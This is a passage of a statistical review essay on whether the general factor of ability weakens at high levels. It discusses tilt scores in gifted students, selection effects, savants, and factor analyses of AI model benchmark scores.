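| Graduate degree in mathematics, physical science, engineering or computing | 34% | 32% | 8% |
| Graduate degree in humanities or arts | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Share of accomplishments in science and technology, rather than humanities and arts | 76% | 50% | 35% |

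The percentages for accomplishments are based on only 53 items, such as publications, inventions and prizes, across the three groups. Sex could explain part of the pattern in degrees, because 91% of the high-math group were male and 58% of the high-verbal group were female. But degree choice still differed by tilt within each sex. Among men, 72% of the high-math group and 45% of the high-verbal group chose a first degree in mathematics or a related science. Among women, the figures were 44% and 17%, though the high-math group included only 16 women.

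The differences also appear on tests other than the SAT, so chance errors on that one exam would not explain them. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* describes a study of 144 gifted 13-year-olds, of whom 106 excelled in mathematics, 20 in verbal reasoning and 18 in both. Those gifted in verbal reasoning did better on tests of verbal ability and general knowledge, while those gifted in mathematics did better on tests of non-verbal reasoning, spatial ability and memory for associations.

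*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reviews a much longer follow-up of 563 participants in the top 1%, who had also taken tests of spatial ability. By the age of 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. This work was sorted into four categories: arts, humanities, law and social science; biology and medicine; science and technology; and patents. Mathematics and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variance in category, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. That is impressive after 35 years, but more than four-fifths of the variance remained unexplained.

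Interests partly explain why people with similar abilities enter different fields. *Who chooses STEM careers* followed 1,762 Americans from ninth grade to age 33. Among those strong in mathematics, science and verbal ability, people who valued science more and altruism less were more likely to enter scientific or technical work.

### A dispute about tilt scores

In *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, the psychologist Thomas Coyle reviews his search for the same pattern outside the gifted population. He used a nationally representative survey of young Americans, but could calculate tilt scores only for those who had taken a college entrance exam or its preliminary version. Mathematical tilt predicted degrees and jobs in science and technology, and verbal tilt predicted those in the humanities, with an average standardised effect of about 0.35. After he removed g,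 people with a mathematical tilt also did better on the mathematical part of a military aptitude battery and worse on the verbal part. Coyle thinks this supports investment theory, because spending time on one subject leaves less time for the other.

Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025), in *Still spurious*, reject this conclusion. They point out that the correlation between a tilt and any third measure Z follows from three ordinary correlations. For standardised scores,

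correlation of (M − V) with Z = (rMZ − rVZ)/√(2(1 − rMV))

Suppose another mathematics test, Z, correlates at 0.8 with M and 0.6 with V, and M and V correlate at 0.7. The tilt then correlates with Z at 0.2/√0.6, or about 0.26. If Z is instead a verbal test, with its correlations with M and V swapped, the result is about −0.26. Every test in the example correlates positively with every other, so a negative correlation with tilt is no evidence that one skill grew at the expense of another. It appears whenever two tests of the same ability correlate more closely than tests of different abilities.

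Coyle's allies replied that tilt improves predictions of job performance even after allowing for g and one of the two scores. But predicting an outcome from M and M − V is the same as predicting it from M and V:

b₁M + b₂(M − V) = (b₁ + b₂)M − b₂V

Sorjonen and colleagues confirmed this with data from 476 twins. For example, number and reasoning scores together explained 52% of the variance in verbal scores, and so did number scores together with the tilt between number and reasoning. They also showed that the heritability of a tilt tends to be the average of the heritabilities of its two parts. They argue that, by the logic of tilt research, there should also be genes for the difference between spatial ability and nose length.

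Supporters of tilt answer that a difference between two measures is meaningful only if both depend on a common factor, which would exclude nose length. The critics reply that time spent on one activity is unavailable for another even if the two have nothing in common, as with violin practice and running. They add that what counts as a common factor depends on which other measures are in the dataset. When they analysed only spatial ability and nose length, both loaded weakly on a single factor.

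The critics are right that tilt only summarizes two scores and can't show that investment made them differ. But the two scores contain more information than their total, whatever the cause of the difference. The findings about careers still hold, because they require only that mathematics scores predict scientific work better than verbal scores do.

Coyle also predicts that the effects of tilt grow with general ability, as Spearman's law would suggest, but leaves testing this to future research. There is some reason to doubt it, because specific talents mostly mattered less at high g among the American schoolchildren described earlier. A link between tilt and careers would also be an awkward test, because it depends on three correlations that could all change with ability. Comparing the spread of tilts at different levels of g would be a more direct test.

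### How selection by total score shapes a profile

Many programmes for gifted students select them by total score, which distorts the evidence in another way. If a mathematics test and a verbal test correlate at 0.6 in the whole population, and scores follow a bell curve, the tests correlate at about −0.38 among the 2% of students with the highest totals. These students differ little in their totals, so one with an unusually high mathematics score generally has a lower verbal score than the others.

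The typical gap between a student's two scores is the same in this group as in the whole population, because the total and the tilt are independent. A researcher who compared the group with ordinary students might still wrongly conclude that general ability had vanished at the top.

Selecting people by total score can also give a group a characteristic profile. Suppose that verbal comprehension correlates with total IQ at 0.85 and processing speed at 0.6. Children with an average IQ of 125 would then average about 121 on verbal comprehension and 115 on processing speed, while children with an average IQ of 75 would average about 79 and 85. Processing speed would look like a weakness of gifted children, although the lower-IQ group's profile is just as uneven in the opposite direction.

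Chieffo, Arcangeli and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive, Behavioral, and Learning Profiles of Children with Above-Average Cognitive Functioning*, found a similar but larger gap among 331 Italian children with IQs above 114. The school-aged children averaged 121 on verbal comprehension, 109 on processing speed and 106 on working memory. However, all the children had come to a hospital clinic because of concerns about their development, learning or behaviour, and nearly half of those at school had difficulty with writing. Bright children are probably more likely to need such a referral if their working memory is weak. The study also had no group with lower IQs, so it can't show whether the gap grows with ability.

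### Latent profiles in 5,146 students

*Beyond the Total Score* (Almulhim, Aljughaiman and Alfaiz, 2026) analysed a larger sample of 5,146 Saudi students whose schools had nominated them for gifted programmes, 30% of whom reached the total score cutoff. The test covered mental flexibility, verbal reasoning, mathematical–spatial reasoning and scientific–mechanical reasoning. The study used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into a few groups with similar patterns of scores.

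In grades 3 to 5 and in grades 6 to 8, students fell into three groups with nearly parallel profiles. The groups ranked in the same order on every ability, and none had a distinctive talent. In grades 9 and 10 there were four groups, which again differed mainly in level, except that the highest group had a peak in mathematical–spatial reasoning.

This is evidence against the idea that able students fall into a few sharply different types. It is weaker evidence about how uneven each student's abilities are, because a profile is an average across a group. If half of a group is much better at mathematics than at verbal reasoning, and the other half is better at verbal reasoning by the same margin, the group's average profile is flat.

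The method also tends to produce groups that differ in overall level. The main models assumed that the four scores do not correlate within a group, so differences between groups had to account for all the correlations, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.66 across the whole sample. The easiest way to do that is to divide students into levels along a general dimension. When Almulhim and colleagues dropped this assumption, the models fit better but the groups were less clearly ordered, especially among the oldest students.

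The peak in the highest group is the finding most favourable to the law, but it could reflect a strength that nearly all of these students share, which would not lower the correlations between tests. It could also result from the scoring, because the researchers did not know exactly how the test's developers had standardised the four scores.

Almulhim and colleagues describe another study that did find profiles of different shapes. Of its 360 students, all of whom had scored at least 130 on an intelligence scale, 38% fell into a verbal group and 62% into a non-verbal group. The two results are compatible because a high cutoff removes most of the differences in level, so the remaining students differ mainly in shape.

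### Savants

*Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* describes savants as people with a developmental condition, such as autism, who have a talent far above their own general level of functioning. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* uses a narrower definition that requires cognitive impairment. Most savant skills are in music, art, mathematics, calendar calculation (naming the weekday of any date), or mechanical and spatial tasks.

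A skill can meet either definition and still be ordinary by other people's standards. Prodigious savants, who are rarer, have skills that exceed anything seen in the general population. The best-known example is the autistic artist Stephen Wiltshire, who draws extremely detailed cityscapes from memory. Standard intelligence tests do not measure this ability, so it is hard to place on the same scale as an IQ.

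Estimates of how common savants are depend heavily on the definition. According to the research on social responsiveness, about half of savants are autistic, and 10–30% of autistic people have exceptional abilities. Together, these figures would mean that there are 20–60% as many savants as autistic people, so the higher estimates probably include talents that a strict definition would exclude. In *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) likewise note that reports of autistic talent vary with the criteria, and list overlapping labels from "savant syndrome" to "splinter skills" and "uneven cognitive profile".

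Savants show that extremely uneven profiles are possible, but they don't support the claim that profiles become more uneven as general ability rises. The narrower definition of a savant requires a cognitive impairment, and the broader one doesn't require high general ability. If anything, savants seem to suggest that the most uneven profiles occur at low ability.

That conclusion would also be premature, because the definitions make savants easier to find among people with low general ability. Suppose a talent counts if it is three standard deviations above a person's general level. Someone whose general level is two standard deviations below average then needs a skill only one standard deviation above average, which about one person in six has. Someone whose general level is two standard deviations above average needs a skill five standard deviations above average, which fewer than one in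 three million have. The definition of a savant also excludes very able people who have an outstanding talent but no developmental condition.

### Memory, practice and the independence of skills

Savants usually have an outstanding memory, but only for the area of their skill. A generally powerful memory therefore can't explain the talent, and part of the apparent gift may come from years spent on one subject.

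Calendar calculation shows how much a person could achieve through a narrow interest. An ordinary year has 52 weeks and one day, so a date moves forward one weekday each year, or two if a leap day comes in between. For example, 31 July was a Friday in 1914, a Saturday in 1915 and a Monday in 1916. There are only 14 possible yearly calendars, and they usually repeat in a cycle of 28 years. A person who knew the 14 calendars and the cycle could name the weekday of a great many dates without memorising each one.

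*In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* argues that savants absorb calendar rules from a limited number of calendars, without consciously using a formula. They can also work in reverse, listing the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they name the weekday for a date. This suggests that they understand the pattern flexibly and haven't just memorized dates.

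Calendar calculation is hard to compare with ordinary abilities because few people ever practise it, which may be part of the reason a savant far surpasses others. But practice may not be the whole explanation. In a few documented cases, savant skills appeared after an injury or disease of the nervous system, although these cases are too rare to show how most savants acquire their talents.

Savants show that some complex skills can develop without strong performance on most other tasks. This limits how far bottleneck theories can apply, because if every score were the lower of a central and a specific capacity, a person with a severely impaired central process could not excel at anything. Process overlap theory can accommodate savants more easily, but only if their skills depend little on the executive processes that limit them elsewhere. The evidence comes mainly from the few areas in which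 savants excel, and it may not apply to skills such as planning or understanding an unfamiliar argument.

A population can have a strong general factor even if a few individuals show such independence. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.50, and one person in a thousand is replaced by someone who scores two standard deviations below average on the first and four above on the second. The correlation would fall only to about 0.49.

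## The general factor among AI models and what it leaves out

A single general factor explains even more of the differences among AI models than among people. Some of this comes from comparing small, old models with large, new ones, but a general factor remains when researchers correct for size or release date. The differences it doesn't explain are smaller and harder to pin down. The clearest one separates models that are good at long computer tasks from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics.

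### Early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues compared 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in a text). The three factors fit the scores poorly by the usual standards of psychology, as the researchers expected with so few models.

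The three factors are compatible with a general one. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so by the formula given earlier the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the variance. The factors also correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning and 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, so a higher-order model could place a general factor above them.

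Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 remained. The twelve tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Two less strict selections, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors modelled on human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but found only one, which combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. Models with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored higher on the general factor, though each further increase in size helped less. They left open whether the general factor reflects something like intelligence or only learned expertise.

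### Current estimates

Two of the shares given earlier, 75% for ten benchmarks and 79.4% for twelve, are based on scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and publishes a leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports the 75% for 156 models, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. The 79.4% comes from Zhu.

These results are closer than they look, because the 75% is the share of variance explained by a common factor and the 79.4% is the share explained by a principal component. A factor that explains 75% of the variance in ten tests corresponds to a first-component share of about 77.5%. Both sets of scores come from the same leaderboard, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

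Zhu's sample is also narrower than the leaderboard. Of 548 configurations, 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to enter the study. Only 96 had scores on all twelve, mainly because three benchmarks of professional work and multi-step computer tasks each had scores for only about 110 to 120 configurations. The 79.4% therefore describes the leading models that have scores on these newer tests.

Both studies used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method keeps only components larger than those found in random data in a table of the same shape. In Zhu's table, the first component held 9.53 of the 12 units of variance (one per benchmark), far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second held 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the method kept one factor. It also kept one factor in the study of 156 models.

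Even with a general factor this strong, a model can perform unevenly across benchmarks. If the factor accounts for 75% of the variance in each of two benchmarks that share nothing else, the gap between a model's two standardised scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports that the first component accounts for 76% of the variance in six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but the model with the highest average ranked 441st out of 4,576 in mathematics. When Sha and Zhao weighted the benchmarks at random instead of equally, a different model came first 38% of the time.

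### Correcting for model size

Mixing weak early models with strong later ones raises correlations by itself, as Krakauer pointed out. Test publishers avoid this problem in children's tests by comparing each child with others of the same age, but AI leaderboards don't adjust for a model's size or release date.

Kearns corrected the scores of 4,395 openly available models for size, which ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores came from 19 sets of puzzles in a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. For each set, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that started at the score guessing would earn and predicted a model's score from its parameter count. Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual scores, which left the part that size did not explain.

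The average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The largest component's share of the variance fell from 62% (11.70 of 19 units) to 49% (9.34 units). Size therefore explains about a quarter of the average correlation in these data.

That may understate how much models have in common because of the resources used to build them. Parameter count explained only 12% of the variance in one puzzle set and 52% in another, and it doesn't measure how much text a model was trained on or how good that text was.

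Similarly, Sha and Zhao studied 3,502 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that all fifteen pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively after correcting for model size.

Kearns makes the stronger claim that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance (the variance that the factors explain). In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

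But rescaling the scores, more than including model size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The preferred model did both, rescaling the scores to allow for the S-shaped relationship between capability and performance. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, almost the same as before. This dependence on the scale of the scores is also a problem for studies of the law in people.

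### Correcting for release date

Developers of leading models mostly keep parameter counts secret, so Zhu corrected for release date instead. For each benchmark, Zhu fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only how far each model's score fell above or below the line.

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 with each other and at 0.7 with release date. Then

correlation after date adjustment = (0.79 − 0.7 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.7²) = 0.30/0.51, or about 0.59

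If the two benchmarks had correlated at only 0.49, the date would explain the whole correlation and nothing would remain.

Release date accounted for about half the variance in Zhu's leading factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but parallel analysis still retained one factor. So the general factor reflects more than release date. Models that are better than their contemporaries on one benchmark tend to be better on others too.

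The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. It also depends on whether configurations of the same model are counted separately. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

The general factor's share of common variance is sensitive to the method used. A single factor would account for 100% by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to calculate a share, even though parallel analysis supported only one. Using ranks instead of raw scores raised the share before date adjustment from 74.5% to 94.5%, a larger change than the date adjustment made.

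Among 58 models with known training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them), correcting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, but correcting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Adding the compute correction can make the drop smaller because the share is a ratio. If compute also explains part of the smaller factors, correcting for it shrinks them along with the largest one.

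Adjusting for release date removes real progress as well as coincidence, since later models benefit from better data and training methods. The adjusted result is more useful to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month. Someone comparing a current model with one from two years ago has no reason to ignore the progress in between.

### The second component

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, examines what remains after removing the general dimension. The group applied principal component analysis to its own collection of benchmark scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, the second was borderline in parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

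A model scores high on the second component if it is better at agentic tasks, or worse at vision and mathematics, than its general level would suggest. Agentic tasks require a model to take many steps on its own, such as operating a desktop computer or doing office work in a simulated company. Four agentic benchmarks account for 54% of the sum of the component's squared weights. The largest negative weights are on a test of video understanding, a test of visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

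The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named the component "Claudiness". It interprets the pattern as a result of Anthropic's decision to focus on agentic coding.

The evidence for a weakness in mathematics is limited, because FrontierMath contributes only 7% of the total weight and no other mathematics benchmark has a large weight. Epoch AI also filled in each model's missing scores using scores from the five most similar models, which could exaggerate patterns shared by one company's models. The models at both ends of the ranking date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may differ.

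Epoch AI uses the component to compare two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Both worlds would produce strongly correlated benchmark scores.

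A company whose models excel at agentic tasks but not at advanced mathematics fits the contingent world slightly better than the deep world. Epoch AI does not consider this strong evidence, and suggests testing models on something unusual that nobody has trained them to do. If their scores still followed the general dimension, that would favour the deep world. Such a test is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the training data contain.

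*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split between companies. It gave each of 179 models a capability number and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty number, then predicted scores from the difference between the two. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average.

However, the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. The finding does not independently confirm Epoch AI's result, because the scores come from Epoch AI's collection.

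Zhu extracted three factors from the date-adjusted data. The first combined agentic and work-like tasks, the second combined science questions with following instructions, and the third consisted mainly of very hard physics. The table shows the two benchmarks with the highest loadings on each factor.

| Benchmark | Agentic work | Science questions and instructions | Hard physics |
|---|---|---|---|
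| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

A loading can exceed 1 here because the factors are correlated. Those correlations are as high as 0.72, so even this solution is consistent with a substantial general factor. The physics factor may also be partly an artifact of difficulty, since most models score close to zero on CritPt.

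Standard benchmarks may not measure some abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes picture puzzles in which models had to find the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract patterns. However, the study tested only ten models, and only six had ARC-AGI 2 scores. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

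### Whether more factors improve predictions

Zhu also tested whether the leftover differences help predict scores. Zhu hid the scores on each benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other eleven, once using only a model's average score and once using three factors.

For the four benchmarks closest to paid work, the average accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors for 81%. The gain was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero. The gain was slightly larger on average for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to work-like tasks. Four factors did better than three, but a fifth added almost nothing.

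These results come from linear methods, which predict a score from a weighted sum. With two decision-tree methods, the three factors did clearly worse than the average. The linear results are more believable, because the tree methods were less accurate and 96 configurations is a small sample for such flexible methods, but the reversal is still a reason for caution about the four-point gain.

Extra factors can help even though parallel analysis keeps only one, because a second factor can contain useful information and still fail the test. The test is very hard for a second factor to pass when the first is this dominant. Zhu's first component accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven components. To pass the threshold of 1.57, the second would need 64% of that remainder. It holds 37%, which is four times what it would hold if the remainder were spread evenly.

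### Why the number of factors varies

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors among AI models, far more than Zhu. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and gave the factors names such as long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Published counts range from one to eight:

| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Factors |
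|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of models specified in advance | 2, one of them general |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

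The rule for keeping factors explains part of the disagreement. Kaiser's rule keeps every component that accounts for more variance than a single test, which keeps far too many when a small sample has many tests. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 components would pass. Maimon and colleagues also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance together, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. Different rules can also give different numbers of factors for the same data. In Zhu's table, a criterion that weighs better fit against extra complexity selected four.

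The result of parallel analysis depends on the number of models. In random data with the dimensions of Kearns's table, the largest component would hold about 1.1 units of variance, compared with about 1.8 for Zhu's, so smaller factors can pass the test in Kearns's data. This helps explain why Kearns's 19 puzzle sets from a single benchmark produced five factors while Zhu's twelve separate benchmarks produced one.

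Maimon and colleagues also required their factors to be uncorrelated, which spreads any general ability across all eight instead of showing it as a single factor. The general dimension still seems to be there. Among 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores correlated at 0.73 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The plain average of the task scores did at least as well, at about 0.86.

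Adding similar tests also creates factors. The long-document factor includes two versions of the same question-answering test. The eight factors changed little when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, but a factor that comes from near-duplicate tasks would also change little.

Sha and Zhao tried to avoid choosing a cut-off by calculating an effective number of dimensions:

effective dimensions = 1/(sum of the squared shares of variance)

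The number of dimensions in a set of benchmarks can be estimated by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares of variance that each component holds. The result is 1 if one component holds all the variance and 6 if six components hold equal shares. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the first of six components holds 75.6%. If the other five split the rest evenly, the result is 1/(0.756² + 5 × 0.049²), or about 1.7, matching the figure Sha and Zhao found. Zhu's twelve benchmarks come to about 1.6 on the same measure, so doubling the number of benchmarks need not add dimensions.

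Test labels are a poor guide to how many dimensions the tests measure. Two of the six leaderboard benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro (a test of academic knowledge), correlate at 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro lowers the effective number of dimensions by less than 0.02, whereas removing an instruction-following test changes it by 0.30. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but the effective number of dimensions among them is only 1.1.

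BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, is at the other extreme, with an effective dimensionality of 29. Most of that is noise from scoring each task as passed or failed. Only eight components were larger than expected by chance, and no more than two or three appeared reliably when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves. Variety of topic does not explain the high number, because a hundred tasks that all used the same software library had almost as many effective dimensions as a hundred drawn from seven libraries.

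The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation. Among all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, mathematics scores correlated at about 0.50 with scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Among 188 models with more detailed published results, the correlation was −0.64.

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to differences in model size between the two groups. Yet after they corrected for size, the correlation was still positive in the larger group (0.32) and negative in the smaller one (−0.63). Selection is a more likely explanation, because the smaller group of 188 includes disproportionately many well-known models. If models become well known by doing well overall, their scores can correlate negatively for the same reason that gifted students' scores do when the students are selected by total score.

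## Whether the general factor weakens among more capable AI models

Nobody has yet shown that the general factor weakens as AI models improve. Krakauer reports a weakening that looks like the one Spearman's law predicts, but it comes from groups of three to eight models. Larger samples of recent models don't settle the question either, because strong models differ less from one another than models in general do, and this smaller spread lowers correlations by itself.

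### A rise and fall across four periods

Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because the early models predate the newer benchmarks and developers stopped reporting scores on the older ones. The main analyses therefore use four benchmarks that many of the models have scores for: MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Some analyses add GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

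Krakauer divided the models into four periods according to how developers were building them, and calculated the first-component share within each.

| Period | Models, 4 benchmarks | Average correlation | First-component share, 4 benchmarks | First-component share, 5 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (February 2019 to February 2023) | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 to March 2024) | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 92% |
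| Mid-2024 (April to September 2024) | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 77% |
| Reasoning (from September 2024) | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | – |

The five-benchmark figures come from seven models in each period. They share four benchmarks and most of the models with the four-benchmark figures, so the two sets of figures are not independent evidence.

Krakauer's explanation is that in the GPT-4 period every developer relied on larger models and more data, so models improved at everything together. Developers then took different approaches. Some built models that use only part of their network for each piece of text, some trained models specifically for code, and some trained models to reason at length before answering.

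This explanation rests on developers' choices, and it would apply equally if the later models were no more capable than the earlier ones. So even a real weakening of the general factor between periods would not establish Spearman's law, just as a difference between age groups does not establish it in people.

Release date is still a fairly good stand-in for capability over several years. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two across 757 models. But developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so any one period contains both weak and strong models.

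### What three to eight models can show

A correlation from so few models is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a margin of error is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = 0.90 and eight models, z is 1.47 with a standard error of 0.45. Converting the ends of the 95% interval back to correlations gives a range from about 0.53 to 0.98.

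For the mid-2024 period, with r = 0.73 and seven models, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.96. The two intervals overlap almost completely, and the difference between the two values of z is only 0.8 times its standard error. The interval for the reasoning period runs from −0.91 to 0.98. The formula gives no interval for the early period because n − 3 is zero.

These calculations treat the average of six correlations as a single correlation. The average is only slightly less noisy than a single correlation, because all six come from the same few models. Reliably telling a correlation of 0.90 from one of 0.73 would take about 56 models in each period.

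The 64% share in the reasoning period is even less informative than its interval suggests. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so random scores on four benchmarks would give a first-component share of roughly 60%. In Krakauer's parallel analysis, the first component's share exceeded 64% in one of every twenty random datasets for seven models, and it would do so far more often with four models.

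Krakauer reports that parallel analysis retains the general factor, but no second factor, in every set of models large enough to test. In the mid-2024 period with five benchmarks, for instance, the second component accounts for 0.56 units of variance but would need more than 1.80 to be retained. The reasoning period has too few models for parallel analysis to work, and Krakauer calls the two-factor structure in that period a descriptive observation.

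Krakauer also notes that the second component exceeds Kaiser's threshold of one unit of variance in the early period (1.24) and the reasoning period (1.88). Those figures are on a scale that inflates variance in small samples. If they are rescaled so that the components add up to four units, one for each benchmark, they become about 0.83 and 1.41. Only the reasoning period then exceeds the threshold, and Kaiser's rule is too lenient for four models.

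### Adding the models one at a time

In another analysis, Krakauer added models in order of release and recalculated the components at each step. On four benchmarks, the first component's share stayed above 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%, while the second component's share grew from 3.1% to 3.9%.

This doesn't refute the fall within periods. As Krakauer acknowledges, the cumulative sample always includes the weak early models, which keep the correlations high. The cumulative figures would therefore barely reflect a change among the newest models.

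A statistical test for a break in the cumulative series gave a p-value of 0.004 for early 2024. However, consecutive steps in the series differ by only one model, and the test compares the real release order with shuffled orders. Shuffling also removes the steady improvement of models over time, so the test can't distinguish that improvement from a change in the general factor.

Krakauer also reports that the effective number of dimensions on five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. That is hard to reconcile with the first component's 90% share at the end of the same series, which implies about 1.2 dimensions. Krakauer's summary of the 19 models gives 1.23.

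When DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, the weights of the five benchmarks on the first component shifted, turning the component's direction by 6.4 degrees. Most of this shift seems to be due to that one unusual model, because removing it from the full sample turns the direction back by 5.6 degrees. Krakauer instead interprets the shift as a change in what general intelligence means for AI models.

### Negative correlations after removing the general factor

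Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of the 19 models with results on all five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of trade-offs, in which a model gains on one kind of task partly by losing on another.

The negative average is almost entirely a product of the arithmetic. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight on the first component, so removing it leaves each model with remainders that add up to about zero. If a model is above its general level on one benchmark, it has to be below on others. Suppose the remainders for k benchmarks have equal variance and an average correlation of r. Their sum has a variance proportional to

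k + k(k − 1)r = 0

which gives r = −1/(k − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks. Krakauer's average is −0.24, so models with no trade-offs whatever would produce about the same figure.

The pattern among the ten correlations could still be informative. After the removal, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, one from each pair, correlate at −0.80.

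The two pairs also differ in difficulty. As models get stronger, their scores level off near the maximum on easy tests but keep rising on hard ones, and a linear component can't fit both patterns. It would leave residuals that separate easy tests from hard ones even if a single ability produced all the scores.

Krakauer repeated the calculation within periods to check whether the pattern was stable. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond was −0.74 in the GPT-4 period and −0.77 in mid-2024, but the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 over the same interval. Each period included only seven models, so both the stability and the drop could be due to chance.

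The correlations show no sign of trade-offs under a different adjustment. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date instead of removing the first component, all ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and parallel analysis still kept one factor.

### The narrow range among strong models

Krakauer points out that 77% is also the share in mid-2024, and concludes that the fall from 92% can't be due to steady improvement over time, since the models within a period span only a few months. But the GPT-4 period lasts 13 months, and the mid-2024 period only six. The GPT-4 period also includes some very weak models. Its scores on Krakauer's scale from 0 to 100 range from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat to at least 58, the score for GPT-4.

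Range restriction could explain the difference. Suppose general ability accounts for 90% of the variance in each benchmark during the longer period. If models in the shorter period were 45% less spread out in general ability and the specific variance stayed the same, the correlation between benchmarks would drop from 0.90 to 0.73. This would account for the entire observed fall without any change in how strongly each benchmark depends on general ability.

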